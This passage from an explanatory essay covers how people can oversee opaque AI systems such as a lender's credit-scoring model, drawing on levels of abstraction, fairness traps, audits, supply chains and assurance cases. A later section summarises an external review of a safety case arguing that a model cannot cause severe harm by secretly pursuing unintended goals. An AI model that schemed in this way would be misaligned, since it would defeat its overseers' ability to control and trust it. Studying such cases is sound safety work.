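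Waiting until a system causes harm before overseeing it is even riskier when people cannot see how it operates. Customers had little chance of noticing that a programmer was taking fractions of a cent from them, and a loan applicant whom a model wrongly rejects may assume she was a bad risk. Rules that punish harm work only if somebody detects it, which often depends on testing or record-keeping that the lender will not do unless a rule requires it in advance.

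The lender's manager could likewise begin her list with decisions instead of systems. For each decision, such as refusing a loan or setting an interest rate, she would record every program that can change the result, then choose tests for each program based on how it was built. The COBOL program would go on her list because a fault in it could alter an applicant's data and lead to a refusal. She would not have to decide whether the program is AI.

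## Describing a system by purpose, procedure and mechanism

The lender's manager needs to describe each program on her list, and she can do so in several ways. The scoring model is a means of deciding who gets credit, a procedure that turns an application into a percentage, and a file of numbers on a server. Nobody can explain what the numbers in the file mean, but everyone at the lender knows that the model refuses applicants who score above 20. A system can therefore be opaque under one description and clear under another, and its opacity hinders only overseers who need an opaque description.

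### Choosing what to observe

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, defines a level of description, which he calls a level of abstraction, as any finite, non-empty set of observables. A wine taster might choose colour, acidity and sweetness, while a buyer needs the maker, vintage and price. An observable is a typed variable, which is a name together with the set of values it may take, plus a statement of which feature of the system it represents. If Peter uses $h$ for people's height in feet and Ann uses $h$ for their height in metres, they have the same typed variable but different observables.

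The lender's model could have these two levels, among many others:

| Level | Observable | Possible values | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | *debt* | 0, 1, 2, … | What the applicant owes, in euros |
| Decision | *missed* | 0, 1, 2, … | Payments she has missed |
| Decision | *score* | 0, 1, …, 100 | Her predicted chance of default, in per cent |
| Decision | *outcome* | approve, refuse | What the lender does |
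| Network | $x_1, \dots, x_k$ | Real numbers | The entries on her application, rescaled |
| Network | $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ | Real numbers | The parameters |
| Network | $a_1, \dots, a_h$ | Real numbers | The outputs of the hidden units |
| Network | $p$ | 0 to 1 | The network's final output |

Some combinations of values never occur. Floridi therefore adds a behaviour, a condition that holds for exactly the combinations the system can produce. At the decision level, part of the behaviour is

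$$\text{outcome} = \text{refuse} \iff \text{score} > 20.$$

At the network level, the behaviour is the arithmetic that produces each unit's output and finally $p$. The score is $100p$ rounded to a whole number, so a score of 23 corresponds to every $p$ from 0.225 up to 0.235. Similarly, "red" on a traffic light corresponds to a band of wavelengths, which whoever builds the light needs to know but drivers don't.

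The level of description determines which questions people can ask about a system. At the decision level, an applicant can ask whether she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, but not which hidden unit raised her score. The network level includes the hidden units but not the lender's actions, so it is not enough on its own to establish whether a refusal was lawful.

Neither level is enough to reveal discrimination, for much the same reason that one toss cannot show whether a coin is fair. As Floridi points out, a coin's fairness appears only at a level with an observable for a long list of tosses. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 75 per cent of everyone else. In samples of $n$ people from each, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance tends to move it) is

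$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.75 \times 0.25}{n}}.$$

With 20 people in each sample, this is about 15 percentage points, as large as the gap itself. With 500 it is about 3 points, and such a gap would very rarely arise by chance. A refused applicant cannot detect the difference because she knows of only one decision, but a regulator with the lender's records can.

Having too few observables can also make an orderly system look random. Floridi imagines watching a game of chess while seeing only which column each piece is in. Whether a move captures a piece seems to be luck until the observer can also see the rows. Similarly, a loan officer who sees application forms but not credit bureau files may notice that two identical forms received different scores and conclude that the network is erratic. She needs the bureau files, and an explanation of how the network works internally would not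 replace them.

### Four questions about a loan

Floridi lets an investigator choose any observables that suit the purpose. David Marr, whose levels Creel adapted, instead named three levels at which to explain any device that processes information. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) lists them as computational theory, representation and algorithm, and hardware implementation.

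Marr illustrates the three levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices, and addition is appropriate because a shopper should pay the same whatever order the goods come in. At the algorithmic level, it might add the digits from right to left and carry. At the implementational level, it does this with wheels or transistors. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates that an implementation could be code on a laptop or a person sorting index cards by hand.

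Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, links each level to different questions. The computational level concerns what a system does and why, the algorithmic level concerns how it does it, and the implementational level concerns where it does it.

Someone who asks what the scoring model does wants the rule $f$ that takes applications to scores. Asking why, in the sense used here, means asking what pattern in the world $f$ tracks, such as a tendency of people with heavy debts to default. Zednik illustrates the difference with a well-known story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It classified the photographs correctly, but only because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud, which a list of its outputs would not have revealed.

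Zednik calls investigating the world in this way "looking out", as opposed to "looking inside". In his example, a bank uses a system to score loan applicants, and three people can each learn what they need without looking inside it. The teller has to know what to type, including whether a date of birth starts with the year or the day. The employee who makes the decision has to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. An examiner has to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with default.

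An engineer usually needs to know how a system works internally. Zednik imagines a network that scores applicants and has formed a category similar to "foolhardy" from a complicated mixture of inputs. The network puts one applicant in this category because she once fell for a Ponzi scheme. An engineer who wants to change this has to find the category and learn how it affects the score.

| Person | Level | Question | How to answer it | Feasible for a neural network? |
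|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Computational (why) | Which facts about me counted, and do they bear on repayment? | Check her file and vary the entries | Largely |
| Auditor | Computational (what and why) | Whom does the model refuse, and what pattern does it follow? | Compare many scores with groups and repayments | Largely, for the cases tested |
| Engineer | Algorithmic, sometimes implementational | How does the model reach a score, and what should I change? | Study the units and parameters | Only in part |

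In the interview study *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), one early builder of systems that combine several language models said that developers need to see a system's workings in detail to isolate bugs, while users are better off with summaries.

Zednik's division between "why" and "how" is a little too sharp for applicants. He held that the GDPR entitles them to know why but not how, arguing that their data belong to them while the processing methods belong to the company. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment has since given CK a right to learn the procedure the firm actually applied to her data, which is at least part of the "how".

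People other than engineers also ask "where" questions. An applicant may want to know which country her data are in, because that affects which law protects them. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, add what they call material transparency, which covers a system's energy use, hardware and labour conditions. They cite a 2019 estimate that training some AI systems emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. An overseer can investigate all of this without knowing what the system has learned.

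The levels are less distinct in a neural network than in a cash register. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, since the parameters are both the procedure and the form in which the machine stores it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) concerns networks that do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether different networks solve this problem in the same way, since their circuits differ. The paper identifies a single abstract solution that the circuits share. It calls this solution an algorithm but places it at Marr's computational level, so even specialists evidently find the boundary hard to draw. The result is useful to anyone comparing two versions of a scoring model, because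 networks whose parameters look unrelated may still work alike.

A question can be asked at the right level and still have no answer. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) recommends first checking whether the system's structure contains the information needed to answer it. If it doesn't, explanation methods may still produce an explanation, but it will be approximate at best and misleading at worst. For example, a lender that kept no copy of an old model can no longer find out why that model refused someone.

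### What can stay closed

Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, applies a similar distinction to ethical questions. A system's functional characteristics are its tasks, such as predicting default, and the goals they serve, such as deciding who gets a mortgage. Its structural characteristics are the training data, the learning algorithm, the learned model and the procedures that developers follow. (Kroll's division between knowing how people designed a system and measuring what it does cuts across this one.)

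Ratti uses the distinction to separate three activities, all called AI ethics. Ethics *and* AI means comparing a system's functions with values that society already holds, without examining the system's structure. Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation belongs here because it relies on what people need when they are refused something, not on how networks compute. Ethics *in* AI means trying to build values into the structure, for example by choosing a measure of fairness and training a model to satisfy it. Ethics *of* AI means studying how systems and established practices such as medicine or education change each other.

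Ratti thinks critics often judge one of these activities by the standards of another. Luke Munn, for instance, complained that ethical principles for AI are too vague to apply. Ratti replies that principles, unlike rules, are there for people to weigh against each other, and that a community then has to turn them into standards. His reply is fair to the philosophers, but it doesn't excuse a lender that publishes its principles and never turns them into standards.

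The ethics of AI requires the most information, because the same object can have different effects in different places. A bicycle is more useful in the Netherlands, where cycle paths are widespread, than in the Amazon rainforest, and nobody could learn this by examining the bicycle.

Ratti's main example is a widely used program that rated patients' health risks. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it rated black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. The program used spending on health care as a stand-in for risk. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One has insurance and a clinic nearby and will spend $8,000 on care next year, while the other has neither and will spend $3,000. A model that predicts both sums perfectly will still rank the uninsured patient as healthier.

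According to Ratti, such a harm is difficult to anticipate from function and structure alone, without looking at the people the system will serve. That seems right, but the opacity of the learned model is not the cause, since anyone who knew that the program used spending and that some sick people can't get treatment could have predicted the error.

People can also settle many ethical questions about the lender's model without examining its structure. They can decide whether a lender may refuse mortgages based on an automated score by considering what the score is for and how much harm a mistake does. They can find out from the lender's records whether its refusals fall more heavily on one group. Other questions require access to the structure, but only to a part that people can read. People need to see the data and the contracts to judge whether the vendor had permission to use past borrowers'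 data, and the loan labels to judge whether the developers should have counted a payment two days late as a default.

The learned model itself matters most for repairs, as with Amazon's hiring program, and for faults that no one has thought to test for.

### Five traps in a fair model

Computer science students learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore everything else. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit misleads people who try to build fair models, and they describe five traps these people can fall into. They say fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and a model is only one tool within them.

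The framing trap is the mistake of assessing only part of a system for fairness when the whole system has to be fair. Suppose a model recommends refusing 40 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, so the vendor guarantees equal treatment. The lender's staff then approve 20 of the 40 men anyway, but only 2 of the 40 women. The lender ends up approving 80 men and 62 women, making the women's approval rate 0.775 times the men's. The vendor's guarantee was true only of the recommendations, so it did not protect the women from unequal final decisions.

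A model that works fairly for one lender may not for another, a problem known as the portability trap. Programmers value code they can reuse, and the same software can predict loan defaults, reoffending or poor performance at work. But a recent change of address may be a warning sign in a town where most people own their homes, and less so in a region of seasonal work, where many reliable borrowers move every year.

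Developers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. One common formula requires a disparate-impact ratio of at least 0.8, a threshold taken from a US employment regulator's guideline. In law, this ratio is only the start of the inquiry. An employer may then show that its test is relevant to the job, and the other side may reply that an equally effective and less discriminatory test was available. The reason for a decision also matters, and a formula that uses only outcomes cannot account for it. For example, two lenders might approve exactly the same people, one because it considered their debts and the other because its managers wanted to keep a minority out.

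The ripple effect trap is forgetting that people react to a new system. Selbst and colleagues mention that people learn to game credit scores. If borrowers discover how heavily missed payments count, some will take out a new loan to pay an old one on time. Missed payments then become a poorer guide to default, and the lender's test results go out of date even though the model hasn't changed. Staff may also start to defer to a score because it looks rigorous.

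Finally, the solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology. A lender could spend years making a model for very small loans fair without considering whether to offer the loans to everyone with a regular wage instead. Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers consider this trap first, before they build anything.

### When the level is wrong

Someone who favours describing systems by levels can reply that these designers chose the wrong level. This is true of the framing example, where the vendor's guarantee covered only the model's recommendations. Adding an observable for what the lender finally does reveals the gap. Selbst and colleagues largely agree. They want designers to include at least one social element as well as a technical one within the system's boundary, and they accept that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction.

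The reply also works for portability, as long as someone knows which local facts to add. It is less helpful with ripple effects. A lender can plan to monitor how borrowers and staff react, but it can't observe their reactions until it has used the model for a while, so it would need a pilot study.

The reply is weakest against the formalism trap. A lender can record its approval rates, its reasons and the results of appeals, and people may still disagree about whether it is fair. Adding more observables won't give them a way to settle the disagreement. Selbst and colleagues add that some situations would take an impossible amount of information to model. They conclude that people should strongly resist introducing new technology in those situations, which amounts to saying that no usable level exists for them.

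A lender could exploit the freedom to choose a level by reporting its model's accuracy for all applicants together and recording nothing about which group they belong to. *The method of levels of abstraction* (2008), an earlier article by Floridi, briefly addresses the philosophical worry that his method leads to relativism. He would presumably reply to the lender's case that a level is good or bad for a given purpose, and that the investigator has to state the level openly. An auditor who reads the lender's list of observables will then notice what is missing. This protects applicants only if the auditor or regulator, not the lender, decides the purpose.

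### Transparency by degrees

In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif, like Humphreys, treats opacity as relative to a person. It depends on what she knows, how much information she can take in and what she wants from the model, so a model can be more transparent to her in some respects than in others. Following Boge, Greif distinguishes not seeing how a model operates from not seeing what it represents, and he notes that either can occur without the other. A model's predictions may be intelligible although its workings are obscure, and someone may understand its workings without knowing how they relate to borrowers.

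Greif explains the second possibility with an analogy. A single brushstroke in a painting may depict something, but the letters of an alphabet mean nothing until they form words. He thinks the elements of a computer model are like letters. The same few operations can model the weather or a bank's customers, so nobody can tell from the operations alone what a model is about. Making a network less complex would not remove this difficulty. People have to interpret the model as a whole, using what they know about the world.

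The analogy leaves some room for hope, because scholars have deciphered unknown scripts. They could not do it from the signs alone, but they could compare the Egyptian text on the Rosetta Stone with the Greek one. Researchers can similarly compare the activity inside a network with known facts about the applicants. Greif accepts that outside knowledge sometimes makes a model intelligible, but he expects that in other cases it never will.

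If transparency varies like this, then the claim that "no one knows how and why it produces its outputs" is incomplete unless it specifies a person and a level. Floridi recommends stating the level to prevent fallacies in which an argument shifts between levels. The argument from opacity to intractability appears to commit such a fallacy because its "how and why" is ambiguous, as Kroll's objection showed. The premise that overseers need this knowledge is most plausible at the computational level, while the premise that no one can have it is most plausible at the algorithmic level. An auditor may therefore know enough to oversee a model even if its engineer cannot explain it.

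However, two models can look the same at the decision level and differ internally. The two perceptrons trained on the same borrowers in different orders, for example, disagreed only about a new applicant. An auditor with only the past decisions could not have told them apart. She would have had to try an application unlike any the lender had received, or inspect the weights, which was easy with only two weights to read.

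## Dividing a system into components, stages and claims

An auditor who cannot interpret the weights of a lender's neural network can still check the credit files that go into it, the cut-off the lender applies to its scores, and the employees who review refusals. Checking these one at a time is far easier than checking everything together, but it works only if the parts don't affect each other too strongly.

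### Nearly decomposable systems

In 1962, Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, used the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who learns nothing until all ten dials are right will try, on average, half of the $100^{10}$ combinations, or $5 \times 10^{19}$. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. The clicking safe is easy to open because each dial gives its own signal and a dial that is right stays right whatever happens to the others.

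In most real systems the parts do affect each other. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact much more strongly within themselves than with each other. He imagined a building with good insulation between its rooms and only thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Let room A contain cubicles 1 and 2, and room B cubicles 3 and 4. The number $r_{ij}$ fixes how fast the temperature in cubicle $i$ moves towards that in cubicle $j$, per hour and per degree of difference:

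$$R = \left(\begin{array}{cc|cc} 0 & 1 & 0.01 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0.01 \\ \hline 0.01 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.01 & 1 & 0 \end{array}\right), \qquad \frac{dT_i}{dt} = \sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j - T_i).$$

The large numbers all lie in two blocks, one for each room. Suppose the cubicles start at 30, 20, 16 and 14 degrees. After three hours, both cubicles in room A are at about 24.7 degrees and both in room B are at about 15.3. Someone who studied room A alone, assuming no heat could leave it, would have predicted 25 degrees and been wrong by only 0.3.

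Over a longer period room B matters, but its individual cubicles don't. Averaging the equations for cubicles 1 and 2 cancels the heat they exchange with each other and leaves

$$\frac{dM_A}{dt} = 0.01\,(M_B - M_A),$$

where $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the average temperatures of the rooms. One thermometer per room is now enough. After 200 hours the rooms differ by about 0.2 degrees. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had established the general result. A nearly decomposable system behaves approximately like a set of independent subsystems combined with a smaller system that has one variable for each of them.

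Between updates, the vendor of a lender's scoring model may be able to test it without knowing what the lender's employees do each day. Over several years, the lender and vendor affect each other, because the lender's approvals determine whose repayments the vendor can learn from when it retrains the model. To account for this, the vendor would need the lender's approval and default rates for each group, but not a record of every conversation with an applicant.

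Nobody has measured such a matrix for a lending system, so this is only an analogy. The analogy could also mislead an overseer who confuses a narrow connection with a weak one. A credit bureau may send the model only three numbers about an applicant, yet one wrong number can turn an approval into a refusal. The overseer can examine the bureau and the model separately, but she also has to check what passes between them. The parts here include people and organisations as well as computations, unlike Humphreys's modular steps.

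### Data, model, output and use

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) divides an AI system into its data or input, its model, its output, and users' interaction with that output. The paper bases these categories on the OECD's definition of an AI system and uses them to sort 791 measures of AI ethics, most of which address the model or its output.

For an overseer, the main benefit is that she can replace one component and leave the others alone. Suppose the lender refused 20 of every 100 applicants in January and 30 in March. In between, the vendor updated the model and the credit bureau changed how it prepares its files. The lender takes the same 1,000 applicants, obtains their files in both versions, and runs each version through both models. It might find these refusals per 100 applicants:

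| | January model | March model |
|---|---|---|
| January files | 20 | 21 |
| March files | 29 | 30 |

The new model adds one refusal and the new files add nine, whichever change comes first. The lender can therefore start with the files, where it may find that the bureau now counts late phone bills as missed payments. The lender can locate the problem this way without interpreting any of the model's parameters, but only if the vendor has kept the January model.

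The same table can show when the division fails. If the March model refused 45 of every 100 applicants with the March files, and the other three figures stayed the same, 15 of those refusals would result from the combination of the two changes, and neither the vendor nor the bureau could find them by testing its own change alone.

The output and its use need separate checks. If a score of 23 means a 23 per cent chance of default, an employee may misread it as 23 points out of 100 for reliability, which would reverse its meaning. The model and the score would both be correct, so only a test with employees would expose the mistake.

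### Layers of governance

Different people usually look after these components, and most of them never meet the lawyers who know what the law requires. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) describes the connection between them as an hourglass. The top is the organisation's environment, including laws, ethical guidelines and pressure from customers or investors. In the narrow middle, managers turn these demands into a strategy, a set of values and a level of risk they will tolerate. At the bottom, developers and other staff apply the managers' decisions to each AI system. Information about the systems also has to travel back up.

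The lender's managers are the first to deal with its legal duty to give reasons. They might require staff to be able to reproduce any refusal for two years, and the technical team would then store each application with the version of the model that scored it. If the team tries to reproduce 200 refusals and fails on three, it has to tell the managers, who can decide whether to spend more on storage.

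The bottom layer covers eight areas, including data, risks, accountability and legal compliance. Mäntymäki and colleagues break these down into tasks, beginning with giving each system an identification number and a register entry. They developed the hourglass with companies and tested it with a large Finnish financial firm. Staff can complete many of the tasks without understanding what a network has learned. But a completed task shows only that someone did the work. A lender, for example, could register, document and monitor an unfair model.

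The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar division within the companies that develop these models. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign four responsibilities for managing systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, computing power and information. Without those resources, they would be like the lender's manager who answers for a model but cannot stop it.

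Auditors can divide their work in a similar way. *Auditing large language models* (2023), also by Mökander and colleagues, proposes three audits for language models and the products built on them. The last column of this table applies each audit to a lender's mortgage chatbot.

| Audit | What auditors examine | A question about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The model developer's procedures, division of responsibilities and risk management | Who could have delayed the model's release, and on what grounds? |
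| Model | Its capabilities and limits before anyone adapts it to a particular use | How often does it misread a long contract? |
| Application | The purpose, legality and continuing effects of a product built on it | Do applicants with poor English get worse answers? |

Governance auditors need the most access, including to staff, internal documents and training data. They also create an audit trail, a dated record of the developer's choices and tests, which can show whether a fault was hard to avoid or neglected. One study found that commercial gender-recognition programs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. All the providers quickly improved their programs after the findings appeared, which suggests they could have done so earlier.

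The audits work only if the auditors coordinate them. Those who monitor the chatbot may discover that it gives bad advice about early repayment, but they cannot retrain the underlying model. A governance audit can check whether the model's developer has a procedure for receiving and acting on such reports. *Auditing large language models* also recommends that auditors be independent of the developer but work with it, because the developer has much of the necessary expertise. This is sensible, though an auditor who depends on the developer for advice may find it harder to criticise the developer.

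### Companies beyond the horizon

A lender may buy a chatbot from one software company, which rents a language model from a second, which runs it on the computers of a third. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that a company normally knows which companies it deals with directly, and perhaps which ones those companies deal with, but little about any further away. They call this limit the accountability horizon.

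The horizon is a serious problem for risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a system was made and how people use it. The model's developer cannot foresee every use its customers will find, and the customers don't know how the developer trained and tested the model. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows enough about both to assess the risks reliably. They therefore doubt that governance based on risk management suits such supply chains at all.

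A chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's question, can come from several companies. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in a supply chain can add its own instructions but can't see the others'. The model's developer might tell the chatbot to keep answers short, and a software company might tell it to avoid discussing competitors. A lender using the chatbot might then ask it to list every risk of a mortgage and wonder why it leaves some out. All of these instructions are in plain language, so the lender's problem is that it can't see them, not that it can't interpret the network.

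Researchers can map part of these chains from public documents. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) began with 36 developers of general-purpose models and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 documents. Their dataset covers about 9,700 organisations. One link runs from OpenAI to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand and found that 45 were correct in every respect they examined and one was partly wrong. They could not check the other four.

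A regulator could use the map to find out which companies many others depend on, but not to reconstruct the decision to refuse a loan. Public documents omit private contracts, and even a contract does not show what data passed between two companies on a particular day.

### An assurance case for the lender

To show that a lender should use the model, someone has to combine the findings about the components and the companies into an argument. An assurance case is a structured argument that divides a claim about a system into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

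In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) extend the method to fairness. Their example is a system that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Statistics are only part of the evidence. Developers might also supply records of meetings, for instance, to support a claim that a suitably diverse team designed the system. The paper also covers fairness to the doctors, who could lose skills by relying on the predictions.

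A lender could begin its own case with this claim: "Until its next update, version 3 of the scoring model is fair enough to use for consumer loans of up to €10,000, provided that employees review every refusal." It might then divide the claim as follows:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the evidence requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The lender had good reasons for its standards of fairness | Legal advice and records of meetings with borrowers | Documents |
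| 2. The training data suit these loans and have correct labels | The vendor's description of the data and a sample of past loans | Documents and records from the vendor |
| 3. Applicants' files are accurate | A comparison of 500 files with the original papers | Records |
| 4. A score means the same risk in every group | Later repayments, including those of some applicants approved despite high scores | Tests and records |
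| 5. The disparate-impact ratio is at least 0.8, or no equally accurate model has a higher one | Approval rates and results for other models | Tests and records |
| 6. Employees notice wrong scores | The share of planted errors they catch | Tests |
| 7. Refused applicants receive true reasons and can appeal | Scores recalculated with the stated factors changed, and the outcomes of appeals | Tests and records |
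| 8. The model has learned nothing that would make it unfair in cases nobody has tested | A study of what the network has learned | Insight into the model |

Only claim 8 needs insight into the model. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks opacity makes the whole system impossible to assess, but the lender must still support all eight claims, because the top claim fails if any of them does.

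The lender could avoid claim 8 by narrowing the top claim. It might use the model only for applications similar to those it has tested and send the rest to a loan officer. This reduces the danger without removing it, because someone has to decide what counts as similar. An applicant's income and debts may each be ordinary even though no past applicant had that combination.

Evidence also needs a warrant, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for the reason that connects evidence to a claim. A disparate-impact ratio of 0.83 supports claim 5 directly, but it supports the top claim only if the ratio is a suitable measure of fairness for these loans. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) suggests that a project team might defend its choice of measure by explaining that a representative group of experts and affected people agreed on it after discussion. Critics can then challenge the group's composition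 or its decision, which they could not do if the lender published only the number.

Dividing a claim makes each part easier to check, but it raises the standard that each part must meet. If each of the eight smaller claims has a 95 per cent chance of being true, and the chances are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66.$$

If the eight parts are not independent, confidence in the top claim could be as low as $1 - 8 \times 0.05 = 0.60$. A lender that wants to be 95 per cent sure of the top claim therefore needs much more than 95 per cent confidence in most of the parts.

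Several pieces of evidence for one claim may also support it less strongly than they seem to. Suppose two tests each miss one serious fault in ten. If they fail independently, only one fault in 100 gets past both. But if both rely on the same faulty repayment records, they may miss the same faults, in which case the second test adds nothing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, warns against combining evidence without considering common causes of failure.

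### What reviewers have found

Assurance cases for AI have begun to move from theory into practice. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, gives every system the same top claim, that it will achieve its purpose within a defined scope and without unacceptable risks. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies an assurance case to a digital twin, or computer model, of air traffic over the UK. Developers of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have included safety cases in their safety policies.

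Feakins and colleagues think much of the work on safety cases for these models misunderstands the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of a project and use it to change the design. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the argument for their safety. AI researchers have mostly written about how to justify releasing a model after it has been trained. Feakins and colleagues fear that this will lead to "paper safety", in which a document merely approves decisions that a company has already made.

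They also criticise a proposal for a separate safety case for pre-training, because choices at one stage of development affect the others. This objection seems too strong if it applies to every separate safety case, since specialists still have to examine each stage. It is fair when applied to a company that never combines the results. For example, a developer might filter dangerous chemistry out of the pre-training data and then add some of it back in post-training.

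A review of a real case supports some of their criticism. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Let $H$ stand for the ability to cause such harm, $S$ for a very high level of stealth, and $A$ for sufficient awareness of its own situation. The argument was

$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

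The company supported the second premise with tests of the model. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the case. They praised its clear structure but found that it did not define severe harm. They also found it unclear whether "model" included tools and long-term memory, and whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

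The reviewers' most damaging criticism concerned the first premise, which Google DeepMind had based partly on the idea that people under normal supervision cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers replied that in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. Their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the reviewers themselves had set the financial threshold for severe harm at $1 billion. But the CrowdStrike case is enough to show that ordinary supervision doesn't always prevent severe harm.

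The reviewers made these criticisms by reading definitions, asking what the system included, and comparing a premise with events outside AI, none of which required insight into Gemini's parameters. They would have had much more trouble finding the weak premise if the company had published only its conclusion and test scores.

Other difficulties come from the systems themselves. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, which uses a system that helps a government evaluate tenders as its case study, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that traditional safety cases assume a stable design. But a supplier may change a language model without telling the organisation that rents it. The lender's top claim expires at the next update for this reason, but that protects applicants only if the lender learns about the update.

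Often there is also no agreed right answer to test a system against. Lee and colleagues describe a common response, which is to argue that the system is no worse than the process it replaces. The lender could compare its model with its former loan officers, but nobody ever certified that the officers were fair. If they refused minority applicants too often, a model that does so slightly less often will pass.

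### When a supplier holds the evidence

An assurance case assigns evidence to each claim, but the lender may be unable to get that evidence. The organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so, as Piernot and Ana Jankov argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Companies commonly record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but they often don't record the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings, or the processing that followed. A lender could prove that an applicant scored 23 but be unable to establish which configuration produced the score.

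This is a good objection to any division that simply assigns a duty to each company. Cobbe and colleagues made a related criticism of the first draft of the EU's AI Act. The draft could have made a customer that used a service for a new purpose responsible for how someone else had trained the model. Customers who could never show they met such a requirement would have had a reason to pretend they did. The later text meets part of this criticism by giving the new provider a right to information from the original one.

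The vendor has some of the missing evidence, and a lender can demand it in their contract. The contract could also require the vendor to keep the model version, input data and settings for every score until the period for complaints has passed. A large bank might obtain such terms, but Cobbe and colleagues note that major AI providers typically offer customers take-it-or-leave-it contracts. A small lender would need a law, or a regulator that demands the same records from every vendor.

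Trade secrets don't have to prevent this. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an authority or court could examine material that CK could not see. *Auditing large language models* similarly proposes that auditors give the developer's managers a full report and prepare selected findings for regulators and for companies that build on the model. For claim 2, the lender could rely on an auditor's finding about the training data without seeing the data, but it would still need to know what the auditor tested and which model version the finding covers.

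Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it passes between companies, and requiring AI providers to find out who their customers are and what they intend to do, as banks already must. They concede that checks on customers reveal only one or two steps of the chain of companies. Keeping more records also costs money and may expose private information about the applicants the records are meant to protect.

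Other evidence was never recorded, so a right of access cannot provide it. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) tests for this problem in advance by scoring whether the record of an agent's decision is enough to answer a particular question about its governance. A lender could run a simple version by picking 20 old refusals, asking an employee who was not involved to reconstruct each one from the records, and noting every missing fact.

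Lawmakers disagree about what should happen when the evidence remains incomplete. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues for dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That seems fairer than blaming only the lender, but a refused applicant would have to prove who knew and controlled what, and she lacks that information. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped some claimants by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gap this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

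Better access would do little for claim 8, because the vendor doesn't know what the network has learned either.

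## Taking apart a trained network

The lender's claim 8, that its model has learned nothing that would make it unfair in untested cases, calls for studying the network itself. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to divide a trained network into parts that a person can understand and work out how those parts produce an output. Success would remove what Boge calls what-opacity. Most of these researchers work on language models, like the one behind a mortgage chatbot, but the main difficulty already appears in a network with two hidden units.

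### Three features in two dimensions

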